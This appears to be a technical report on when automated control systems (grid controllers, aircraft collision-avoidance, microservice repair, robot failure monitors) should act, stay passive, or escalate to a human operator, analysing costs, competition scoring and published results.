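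Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 if its output fell to 50 MW, and the voltage would rise even if it was already too high. Several large conventional plants were supposed to adjust to the voltage but gave less support than the rules required. Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. They had been reconnecting them, but at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service, and there was no time to connect the rest.

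Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, which reduced the absorption further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it. Each loss raised the voltage and caused more losses. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the total loss at more than 2.5 GW in roughly 78 seconds. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24.

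A controller that acted every five minutes could have run at 12:30 and 12:35 and missed the whole collapse in Spain. Doing nothing is safe only if the plant's automatic controls respond correctly. During the collapse, some of these controls responded too weakly, and the fixed-ratio plants pushed the voltage the wrong way. The useful time to intervene was before 12:32, while the voltage was still within its limits. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

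A voltage trigger would also have needed careful setting. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its main grid, and some plants disconnected while the transmission voltage was still below that, so an alarm set at the legal limit would have come after the cascade had started.

Most of the simulated controllers receive more reward when the lines have more spare capacity, so the damping measures would have counted as a pure improvement. A controller trained in the simulator also cannot learn that these measures have drawbacks, because the simulator regulates voltage automatically.

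Load shedding would have helped in the Ohio blackout, where the voltage was too low, because disconnecting customers would have raised the voltage and reduced the load on the lines. In Spain, automatic load shedding started at 12:33:19 because the frequency was falling. According to Bialek, this further reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more disconnections. An emergency measure is therefore a poor replacement for the do-nothing default if the controller uses it without checking what kind of emergency it is in.

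### When to drop the default

The simplest condition is that time is running out. Let T be the number of steps until protection would disconnect a line if the controller waited, and n the number of steps the remedy takes. Waiting one more step is safe only if

T > n

In the timeline above, T was 2 at 14:00 under the stricter count and n was also 2, so the controller had to start acting then. At 14:05, T was 1 and it was too late to start. Once a line is overloaded, T falls by one at every step in which the overload count rises. Forecasts can be wrong, so a cautious designer would have the controller start a step early.

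When a controller predicts that the grid will fail without action, it has reason to require a smaller advantage before acting. If the grid has only a 10% chance of surviving without action, acting can do harm in at most 10% of such cases. Yet a controller that requires an advantage of 35 percentage points would reject an action that raises the chance of survival from 10% to 30%. In such cases, it should take the action with the highest estimated chance of survival, provided that its model covers the danger at hand.

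The 30-minute rule suggests a different default for the six steps after the loss of a line or a power station. The controller would have to show by simulation that the grid can survive another loss before it may wait. If it can't, it should look for an action that restores the security margin. It should do this even when every line is within its limit, because a grid can still lack that margin, as FirstEnergy's did for 27 minutes.

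A missing reading calls for more care because the controller loses the evidence that waiting is safe but gains no evidence for a particular action. It can assume the worst loading consistent with the neighbouring readings and apply its usual tests to that value.

The designer also has to decide when to restore the preference for waiting. Restoring it as soon as the highest loading drops below the threshold would recreate the first problem, since two lines at 60% are both below it. The preference should return once the grid can again survive the loss of a line.

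## When should the controller call an operator instead of staying silent?

When a controller calls an operator instead of choosing to do nothing, it leaves the decision to a person. Neither choice sends the grid a new command, so the grid looks the same at first. But the call interrupts the operator, and the grid keeps changing while they work out what to do.

### What an operator does with a call

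Grid operators have few tools that suggest solutions. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot et al.) reports that operators mostly explore solutions by hand and check them in a simulation before using them, so finding a good one takes time.

*Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI4REALNET, the EU project behind the 2026 competition, also covers railways and air traffic. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes the project's routine for overloaded lines. A dispatcher checks the grid every five minutes and tries to spot trouble a few hours ahead. The AI assistant recommends an action, along with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for a different action.

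In this routine a person makes every decision, and the software mainly affects when that person looks and what they look at. GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools in a grid control room, only offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and lets them choose, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). AI4REALNET also plans for more independent software. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use case in which the assistant alerts the operator when limited data prevent full autonomy, so it has to choose between acting, waiting and calling the operator.

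### Act, wait or call

The usual starting point is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for machines that classify patterns. Suppose a machine reads handwritten postcodes. A misread postcode costs E, and having a person read it costs D. If the machine's best guess is wrong with probability q, guessing costs qE on average, so the machine should pass the envelope to a person when

q > D / E

If a mistake costs one euro and having a person handle an envelope costs ten cents, the machine should hand over every envelope it has more than a 10% chance of getting wrong.

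In this simple version the person is always right and the envelope can wait. A grid can't wait, and operators make mistakes. The controller also has a third option, doing nothing, which the postcode machine lacks. It therefore has to compare three expected costs:

waiting = p₀B

acting = C + p₁B

calling = A + p(T)B

The first two lines repeat the break-even rule for action costs. B is the cost of a blackout, C is the cost of the controller's best action, and p₀ and p₁ are the risks of a blackout after waiting and after acting. In the third line, A is the cost of the operator's attention and remedy, and p(T) is the risk of a blackout if the operator responds after T minutes, including blackouts that happen before the response.

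Suppose a blackout costs 10 million euros and has a 3% probability if the controller waits. The controller's best action costs 2,000 euros and cuts the probability to 2%. An operator who responded instantly would cut it to 0.5%, but each minute of delay adds 0.1 percentage points, so after 25 minutes the operator can no longer help. The operator's attention and remedy together cost 5,000 euros. On average, waiting then costs 300,000 euros and acting costs 202,000. In the last column of the table, the controller's action instead raises the probability to 4%, so acting costs 402,000.

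| Operator responds after | Cost of calling | Best choice if acting leaves a 2% risk | Best choice if acting leaves a 4% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 105,000 euros | Call | Call |
| 10 minutes | 155,000 euros | Call | Call |
| 20 minutes | 255,000 euros | Act | Call |
| 30 minutes | 305,000 euros | Act | Wait |

With the better action, the controller should call only if the response time is no more than about 15 minutes. With the worse one, it should call if the response time is up to about 24 minutes and stay silent if it is longer. Because of the optimizer's curse, the controller should apply a margin to its estimate of p₁ before making this comparison.

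The controller can also act to reduce the risk of waiting for the operator. Suppose it discharges a battery for 2,000 euros, and this halves the risk that each minute of delay adds. Calling an operator who takes 20 minutes then costs 157,000 euros, which is less than if the controller acts alone.

### The 2021 alarms

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the first L2RPN round that asked controllers to warn an operator. No operator took part. Alarms had no effect on the grid, and the controller kept running it after raising one, so the round tested warnings but not the handover of control to an operator.

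The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. A controller could therefore raise three alarms in a row but then had to wait about 16 hours for the next. With each alarm, it also named which of three regions it expected trouble in.

If the grid survived the week, the alarm score was 100. If it blacked out without a valid alarm, the score was −200. An alarm was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and its score was

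100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

where m is the number of minutes before the blackout, and F is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. The organisers chose 35 minutes as the ideal warning because an operator needs time to study the problem. Alarms counted for 30% of the total score and operating costs for 70%.

A false alarm used up part of the alarm budget, which might leave the controller unable to raise an alarm later, but it carried no separate penalty. The lost alarm mattered little when the budget was full and a lot when only one alarm was left.

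The winner, xd_silly, scored 51.94 for alarms and 57.45 overall. The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, scored 31.17 and 47.63. Both kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In six of the other seven blackouts, the best alarm came only ten minutes ahead, often just after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line. In the seventh, it came 75 minutes ahead, too early to count.

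The alarms were less accurate about where the trouble was. The published scores fit the formula only if its fraction is squared, and if that is the correct formula, eight of the nine valid alarms were for the wrong region.

The winning controller searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if no sequence would relieve the overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more quickly, but it had too little budget for another alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one week, the runner-up raised its last alarm too early, ran out of budget, and then made a long series of switches before the blackout.

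Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The rule gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when paired with a controller that always did nothing, but in only 10 when paired with an expert controller that simulates its actions. Adding alarms for overloads that would follow the loss of a line raised these counts to 21 and 13.

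The do-nothing controller did better at raising valid alarms because its failures are easier to predict. An overloaded grid is likely to black out if nobody intervenes. The expert controller fixes many overloads, so alarms about those are wasted, and the blackouts that remain have more complicated causes. A high rate of valid alarms is therefore no evidence that a controller runs the grid well, and neither controller in this test completed a single month.

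### The 2023 alerts

The 2023 round replaced alarms about regions with alerts about particular lines. As Artelys explains, a controller had to raise an alert when it expected that it couldn't handle a line failure in the next hour. Grid2Op includes an example controller that simulates losing each line the opponent can attack and raises alerts for the worst cases.

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* contains a reward for training controllers to decide when to alert an operator. The reward depends on whether the grid survives for an hour after an attack on a power line and whether the controller had raised an alert about that line beforehand.

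| | Grid survives the hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

Let p be the probability of a blackout if the line is lost. An alert earns 2p − (1 − p) on average, and silence earns (1 − p) − 10p. The alert is better when

p > 1/7

or about 14%. This is Chow's rule with different prices. At the threshold, six out of seven alerts about lines that do fail will turn out to have been unnecessary.

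If the opponent never attacks the line, the reward is zero with or without an alert. A controller could therefore keep alerts active on many lines all day and lose nothing unless one of those lines failed and the grid survived. A real operator would find constant alerts much less acceptable. The competition scored alerts with separate code, so its threshold may have differed.

Artelys reports these results for the top three entries on the private leaderboard.

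| Entry | Total | Operation | Renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The alerts decided first place, since the second entry did better on both other measures. (Accounts of who won differ. Krame Kadurha and colleagues trace LJNAgent to the winning entry.)

The alert score partly measures how well a controller runs the grid, because surviving an attack without an alert earns points. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* compares three ways of coordinating a controller's regional parts. One version completed 135 of 208 scenarios and scored 35.07 for alerts, while another completed 150 and scored 44.61. Part of that gain may come from keeping the grid running more often. To measure how well controllers predict their own failures, the organisers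 could compare alert scores only between controllers that survive about equally often.

The 2026 scoring formula has no term for alerts, although AI4REALNET (2026) lists an alarm function as part of the project's software platform.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

The competitions show how often particular controllers gave useful warnings. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead study what any learner can guarantee if it can consult a mentor. At each step the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, whose choice then takes effect immediately.

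The learner tries to maximise the probability of getting through all N steps without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities for the individual steps. This goal is strict, because a controller that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.999% at every five-minute step has only about a 35% chance of getting through a year without one.

The learner never observes these probabilities, only the actions the mentor takes when asked. To let the learner use those actions in other situations, Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the learner copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

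They prove that even with this assumption, if the share of steps on which a learner asks shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the right action in one gives no information about the right action in the others. A learner that seldom asks must guess in most of them.

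The guarantee requires the mentor's policy to be simple enough that standard methods could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm mostly follows a policy learned from the mentor's answers and asks a few questions at random. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every case in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. As N grows, the share of steps with a question approaches zero, and so does the gap between the algorithm's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

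For a grid, the guarantee is far too slow. The bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to

N^(−1/(2d + 1)) × log N

where d is the number of values that describe a situation. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 32 times as many steps when d is 2. With the 538 values that Li and colleagues use for their 14-substation grid, it takes 2¹⁰⁷⁷ times as many. A designer would need a much shorter description in which nearby situations really do call for similar actions.

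Unlike a control-room operator, the mentor also answers instantly and always follows the same policy. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so it means little if the mentor often fails. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no nearly safe mentor exists. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), presents an agent that performs nearly as well as its mentor while needing less and less help, even when some errors are irreparable.

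### Can the controller's confidence trigger the call?

A simpler rule is to call an operator when the controller's own confidence is low, but recent results for other AI systems are discouraging. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on four language models in tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. Grid controllers estimate uncertainty differently, so these results don't prove that their confidence is unreliable, but they are a reason to test it.

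Accurate confidence at each step isn't enough to determine the risk over a whole day, which also depends on whether errors tend to occur together. Suppose a controller is right 99% of the time at each of 100 steps. It gets through all 100 without a mistake 37% of the time if its errors are independent, but 99% of the time if they always occur together. A controller that multiplies its step-by-step confidence could call the operator far too often if its errors tend to occur together.

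Lin and colleagues argue that the useful question is whether a change of behaviour now would alter the outcome. The same question applies to calling an operator, so low confidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a call. A controller that can't tell which of two harmless regroupings is better has no reason to interrupt anyone. But even if it is certain that a blackout is coming, it should call if the operator has a remedy that the controller lacks, such as cutting off some customers.

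### False alarms and approval by habit

Operators already receive many messages that don't matter. In slides on alarm management from EU grid projects, *Building smarter grids with AI* reports that only about 10% of 8,631,091 historical records were relevant.

A false alarm wastes a few minutes of attention and can make operators slower to answer the next call. In the worked example, if false alarms lengthen the response time from 10 to 20 minutes, the next genuine call costs 100,000 euros more. The cost of attention, A, should include this loss, and a designer who counts only staff time will set A much too low.

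Too few calls, on the other hand, can leave operators unprepared. Marot and colleagues describe operators who stop following a reliable automatic system closely and, when they are suddenly needed, don't know what has gone wrong or where. Silence can also mean that the warning system has broken, as it had in Ohio in 2003. A controller that seldom calls should therefore regularly signal that it is still working, ideally on a display that doesn't interrupt anyone.

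Calling has no benefit if the operator approves every recommendation. In the example, the call would then leave the same 2% risk as the controller's own action, plus the risk from the delay. If the operator takes five minutes to respond, calling costs 255,000 euros, compared with 202,000 for acting immediately.

The L2RPN rounds provide no evidence about whether operators habitually approve recommendations without checking them, because no person answered the alarms. AI4REALNET's evaluation plan includes protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS, the EU's research portal. A high approval rate wouldn't reveal the habit, since approving everything is nearly always right if 98% of the recommendations are good. A better test is to put some deliberately bad recommendations into a training simulator and count how many the operators reject.

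## What do other control systems show?

When a grid controller does nothing, protection devices and automatic balancing keep working. In other control systems, different mechanisms keep running, and sometimes a person or another learned policy stays in charge. Comparing these systems with power grids shows how far the case for doing nothing depends on grid physics.

### Aircraft on converging paths

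Aviation rules require large airliners to carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. For TCAS, doing nothing means issuing no alert. This is usually safe because the pilots keep flying as planned and air traffic controllers keep directing them. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

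TCAS follows hand-written rules. Its intended successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice once a second in a table that engineers compute in advance from a Markov decision process. They assign a large penalty to a near-collision, a small penalty to an alert, and further penalties to reversing or strengthening the advice. A program then works backwards from the moment of possible collision and stores, for each of up to 10 million states, the choice with the lowest expected penalty, which may be to give no alert.

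If the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the best choice can be to delay the alert, even though a collision is possible. In a few seconds it may be clearer which aircraft will pass above the other, and advice given too early might have to be reversed. Kochenderfer and colleagues also show a simplified table that has no alerts in the last five seconds, for a different reason. They assume that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so advice would come too late.

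Setting the penalties took much longer than computing the table, which took about ten minutes. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine versions of the system over fifteen months. The team simulated each version, compared it with TCAS, listed what pilots would find unacceptable and adjusted the penalties. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal. The final version reversed its advice about a third as often as TCAS.

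Early versions also issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more instructions to climb or descend. The team corrected this by raising the general penalty for an alert and adding one that grows with the difference between the advice and what the aircraft is already doing. The added penalty is therefore small when a pilot is told to level off but was about to do so anyway. This differs from the break-even rule because the team chose the penalties for the behaviour they produced, without having to put a value on avoiding an alert.

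Giving an action an infinite cost bans it, which can be dangerous if the model is incomplete. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed the air traffic controller instead of TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that reversing the other crew's advice would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS rules of the time didn't allow it. ACAS X permits one reversal.

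Holland and colleagues distinguish the near-collisions that a system's advice causes from those it fails to prevent. The concept of counterfactual harm depends on this distinction. The table gives each kind as a percentage of the near-collisions that would occur without any system.

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by the advice | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Not prevented | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Published total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

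ACAS X reduced the total by 59%. It also issued 59% fewer alerts according to the abstract and summary of results, or 50% fewer according to the text. It therefore intervened less while preventing at least as many collisions.

The reduction in alerts probably overstates ACAS X's advantage. The team measured it by replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS had issued an alert. This leaves out any encounter in which only ACAS X would have alerted. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for alerting, because ACAS X accounts for uncertainty in the sensors and in pilots' responses, which TCAS does not. A cleaner test would compute several tables that differ only in that penalty.

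Later figures show a smaller safety gain. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cites aviation-authority studies in which the airliner version improved safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65%. According to its February 2026 accident report, no airline was using the system yet.

A system designed to prefer silence can still alert too often if its model leaves out a situation it encounters. The 2012 version of ACAS X issued over a third more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because its model didn't include that procedure. TCAS itself alerts so often on these approaches that pilots often switch off its instructions to manoeuvre (Smith, 2013, *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*).

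TCAS also has a fixed rule for withholding instructions: when a descending airliner is below 900 feet, it doesn't tell the crew to climb or descend. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington. About 20 seconds before the collision, at roughly 450 feet, the airliner's crew had received only the general warning "Traffic. Traffic." The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* states that TCAS worked as designed, and that the altitude limit blocked instructions that could have helped the crew avoid the collision.

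Engineers had set the limit because aircraft waiting on the ground triggered alerts in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so these alerts can be reduced, but nobody adjusted the limit. The NTSB has since objected that legislation requiring only a study of whether lower limits are feasible falls short of its recommendations. An activation threshold on a grid could also stay in place after the reason for it no longer applies.

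### Transformers that wear out

Local distribution grids use tap changers, mechanical switches that raise or lower a transformer's output voltage in fixed steps. Doing nothing leaves the tap where it is, but the voltage still drifts as demand and solar output change. Faster devices such as solar inverters can correct some of this drift.

*Bi-level Off-policy Reinforcement Learning for Volt/VAR Control Involving Continuous and Discrete Devices* (2021) trains one policy for the slow mechanical devices and another for the fast ones. The slow policy's reward subtracts

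C₁ × (tap steps moved) + C₂ × (capacitor steps switched)

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs per step. (Capacitors are another way to raise the voltage.) The policy incurs the cost again when it moves the tap back. Suppose a tap step costs 5 and the better voltage is worth 1 per hour. Raising the tap and later lowering it costs 10, so the move pays only if the need lasts more than ten hours. The controller should therefore ignore a passing cloud.

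This cost is proportional to the tap movement, with no fixed part. It still produces many time steps with no action because a tap, unlike a redispatch order, can move only in whole increments.

*Reinforcement Learning for Volt-Var Control* (2021) reports the effect of increasing the weight on the action cost. The results cover three spring days and don't count tap changes, because the agents adjusted the voltage with reactive power.

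| Weight on action cost | Reactive power used (kVAr) | Voltage score | Shortfall from a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 225 | 0.99994 | 0.00007 |
| 0.002 | 224 | 0.99994 | 0.00007 |
| 0.003 | 217 | 0.99978 | 0.00022 |
| 0.005 | 206 | 0.99979 | 0.00021 |
| 0.01 | 72 | 0.99790 | 0.00210 |

Raising the weight fivefold, from 0.001 to 0.005, cut the agents' activity by only 8%. Doubling it to 0.01 cut their activity by a further 65% and made the shortfall ten times as large. A designer who had stopped testing at 0.005 might have concluded that the exact weight hardly mattered. The drop could come at a different weight on another grid or in summer, so it seems wise to test each new installation well beyond the planned weight.

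Grid companies often limit tap changes directly instead. *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (2026) describes a daily cap as a common rule that is easy to state in words but complicated to build into a learned policy. *Large Language Model as An Operator* (2025) allows a tap changer with 11 positions five changes per simulated day of 96 steps. Its controller, a language model that plans the day in advance, kept voltages much closer to target than no control did. A controller can therefore be useful while leaving the tap unchanged at most steps, at least when it can also switch capacitors.

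### Software that is already failing

Many large online services consist of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that depend on each other. When one fails, an automatic repair system can restart it, but can also make things worse by restarting a program that others need.

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, trained a controller on a test application with 41 services, into which they injected faults such as overloaded processors and broken network links. The controller can choose from 12 repairs, escalate to a human engineer, wait for more evidence, or do nothing. A fault is present every time, so doing nothing leaves a known problem in place and is a much less attractive default than silence in a cockpit.

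The training maximises successful repairs while limiting the expected rate of false repairs, meaning repairs that fail or make the incident worse. It enforces this limit with an adjustable penalty factor λ, as training with a harm limit on a grid controller would. A separate check rejects any repair that would affect too many services, be too hard to undo, or have too uncertain an outcome. The table compares three settings of the limit with a runbook, a fixed list of one repair for each kind of fault.

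| Limit on false repairs | Actual false repairs | Escalated to a human | Incidents resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8% | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 36.5% | 78.6% |
| 20% | 16.2% | 18.4% | 76.8% |
| None (runbook) | 18.3% | 0% | 76.1% |

The controller exceeded the two stricter limits. Dai and colleagues call the limit a hard requirement, but they say their argument for meeting it is not a formal guarantee because it assumes that the training records cover the situations the controller will face.

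The paper emphasises that at the 10% setting the controller makes 39% fewer false repairs than the runbook. Much of this reduction may come simply from escalating cases to people. The formal limit counts false repairs as a share of all decisions, including escalations. If the published rates do the same, escalating a random 36.5% of the runbook's cases would lower its rate from 18.3% to 11.6%, almost as low as the controller's 11.2%. The incidents counted as resolved also include those that a human fixed.

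The comparison is fairer when the learned controllers are adjusted so that each escalates about 34% of decisions. The new controller's false repair rate is then 11.4%, compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for the alternatives, so its advantage is smaller but still real. The results don't show how often the controller chose to wait or do nothing, so they are better evidence for escalating to a human than for inaction.

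The training data would also be hard to obtain elsewhere. It came from a simulated operator that chose a quarter of its actions at random, which no company would let its engineers do on a live service. These random actions gave the learner experience of bad repairs as well as good ones.

### Waiting through an intrusion

Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, shows that even during an attack on a computer system, waiting can be better in the long run than acting at once.

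The model has three states: normal, under attack and failed. In each time step, an attack begins with probability a, and an attack in progress causes a failure with probability f. The controller can wait, which lets the attack continue. It can defend, which stops the attack with probability d. Or it can reset the system, which always ends an attack but repairs a failed system with probability r. Kreidl shows that the best policy always waits in the normal state and resets in the failed one, so only the action during an attack remains to be determined.

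Let A be the cost of each step under attack and R the cost of a reset. If resets always work (r = 1), waiting is cheaper than resetting during an attack when

A < aR / (1 + a)

The right-hand side is the average cost per step of a policy that resets at every attack, so waiting is worthwhile if a step under attack costs less than that average. The chance of failure, f, doesn't appear in the condition because a failed system needs the same reset the controller would otherwise have used earlier.

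In a hypothetical system, an attack begins with probability 0.25 per step and then causes a failure with probability 0.2 per step. A defence works half the time, each step under attack costs 5, and a reset costs 100. On average, waiting costs 12.5 per step and resetting costs 20. Defending costs 15 if each attempt costs 40, which makes waiting the best choice, but only 6.4 if each attempt costs 10.

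The more often attacks occur, the less the controller gains by resetting instead of waiting, because a freshly reset system is soon attacked again. If attacks began only once in 100 steps, the right-hand side would fall from 20 to about 1, and the controller should reset.

The result reverses if a failure is hard to repair. For example, the numbers could stay the same except that a reset repairs a failed system only half the time and each step on which the system stays failed costs 1,000. Waiting would then cost 111 per step, while resetting at the first sign of attack would still cost 20. Kreidl also proves that if r is below f / (f + a), which is 0.44 here, resetting beats waiting whatever the costs are.

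The main analysis assumes that the controller always knows whether an attack is under way, which no real detector can guarantee. With r = 1, it also assumes that a failure does no further harm once the system is running again, which is wrong if data were stolen. A journal rejected the manuscript in 2010 because reviewers found the model too simple to be of practical use, and Kreidl posted it in 2025 with few changes. The manuscript shows that waiting can be the best action, but it includes no data from real attacks to show how often this is the case.

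### Robots that would have finished anyway

Learned policies can control robot arms by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. A separate monitor raises an alarm when it detects signs of failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on such alarms is better than never intervening. Doing nothing here means letting the learned policy continue.

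Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran 1,562 simulated episodes, saved the state of the simulator and the policy at regular points, and restarted from those points 128,340 times. Some restarts let the policy continue. Others first ran a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm stops, may release what it is holding, and pulls back. The researchers used the records of the original episodes to calculate the penalty for a third response, stopping and starting the task again. They set the penalty for a reset at 1 and counted the time for a typical successful attempt as 0.1.

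In the main test of one policy, 13.7% of attempts failed. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the robot arm stopped making progress detected 88% of these failures. These alarms came an average of 87 steps before the time limit, which saved only 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm added 1.24 resets, because the robot abandoned an attempt that would have succeeded and had to start another. One false alarm therefore offset the savings from about 14 correct ones.

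For the first policy, the break-even false-alarm rate was 1.01%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. For the second, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2% to 3.3% of successful attempts.

In the main tests, which used the two policies at full strength, none of the monitors was shown to cost less than never intervening. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then chose the alarm thresholds to minimise cost. For five of the eight combinations of monitor and response, these thresholds raised no alarms on the test episodes. Only one of the eight appeared to reduce cost, and the estimated reduction, 0.006 of a reset per completed task, was well within the margin of error.

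The monitors did much better on standard measures of failure prediction, with 61 of 75 verdicts in their favour. This is partly because every failed episode ran until the 220-step time limit, so a score that only counts elapsed steps separates failures from successes perfectly by the end, when the information is no longer useful.

The response to an alarm also matters. Sending the robot into the recovery routine instead of resetting it reduced the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but this didn't make any of them clearly better than doing nothing in the main tests. A more capable recovery routine might, since this one was a fixed script.

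### Why the answers differ

How well a system does without intervention varies widely. The robots completed 86% and 89% of attempts unaided in the main tests, while the do-nothing agent in van der Sar and colleagues' grid experiments completed no four-week episode. Doing nothing is harder to beat on the robots than on the grid, so a monitor's failure to beat it on a robot isn't evidence that a grid controller should stay passive for a month.

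The same monitor can become worth using when delay does more harm. A failed robot attempt in these simulations wastes time but breaks nothing. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to five resets, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent it, the break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 35%, by my calculation from the published figures. The monitor with a 7.25% rate would then be well worth using. On a grid, most of the harm from delay comes from the chance of a blackout, so a monitor for blackouts can be worth using with many more false alarms than one that only saves time.

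Reversibility can be a basis for choosing between two actions that otherwise look equally good. In an example from Dai and colleagues, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of fixing a fault. They rate the restart at 0.25 for reversibility and the clearing at 0.98, on a scale where 1 is fully reversible. A controller that compared only the chances of success would rank the two equally, even though clearing the cache is safer. In the intrusion model, by contrast, the failure was hard to reverse, which favoured acting early.

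The quality of the policy already in charge matters most for the robots. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened one policy by disturbing its movements, one type of monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The gain was largest in the test where 34% of attempts failed. But the recovery routine made things worse for the weakened policies. In one set of 51 failures, 50 had a point from which the task was still likely to succeed without the routine, but only 43 did with it, probably because the policy could often recover by simply continuing.

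When a policy improves, its monitor has fewer failures to catch but just as many chances to interrupt a success. If the first robot's failure rate fell from 13.7% to 7% and nothing else changed, the break-even false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to about 0.5%. An engineer who upgrades the policy should therefore recalculate the monitor's threshold, because alarms that were worth acting on may no longer be.
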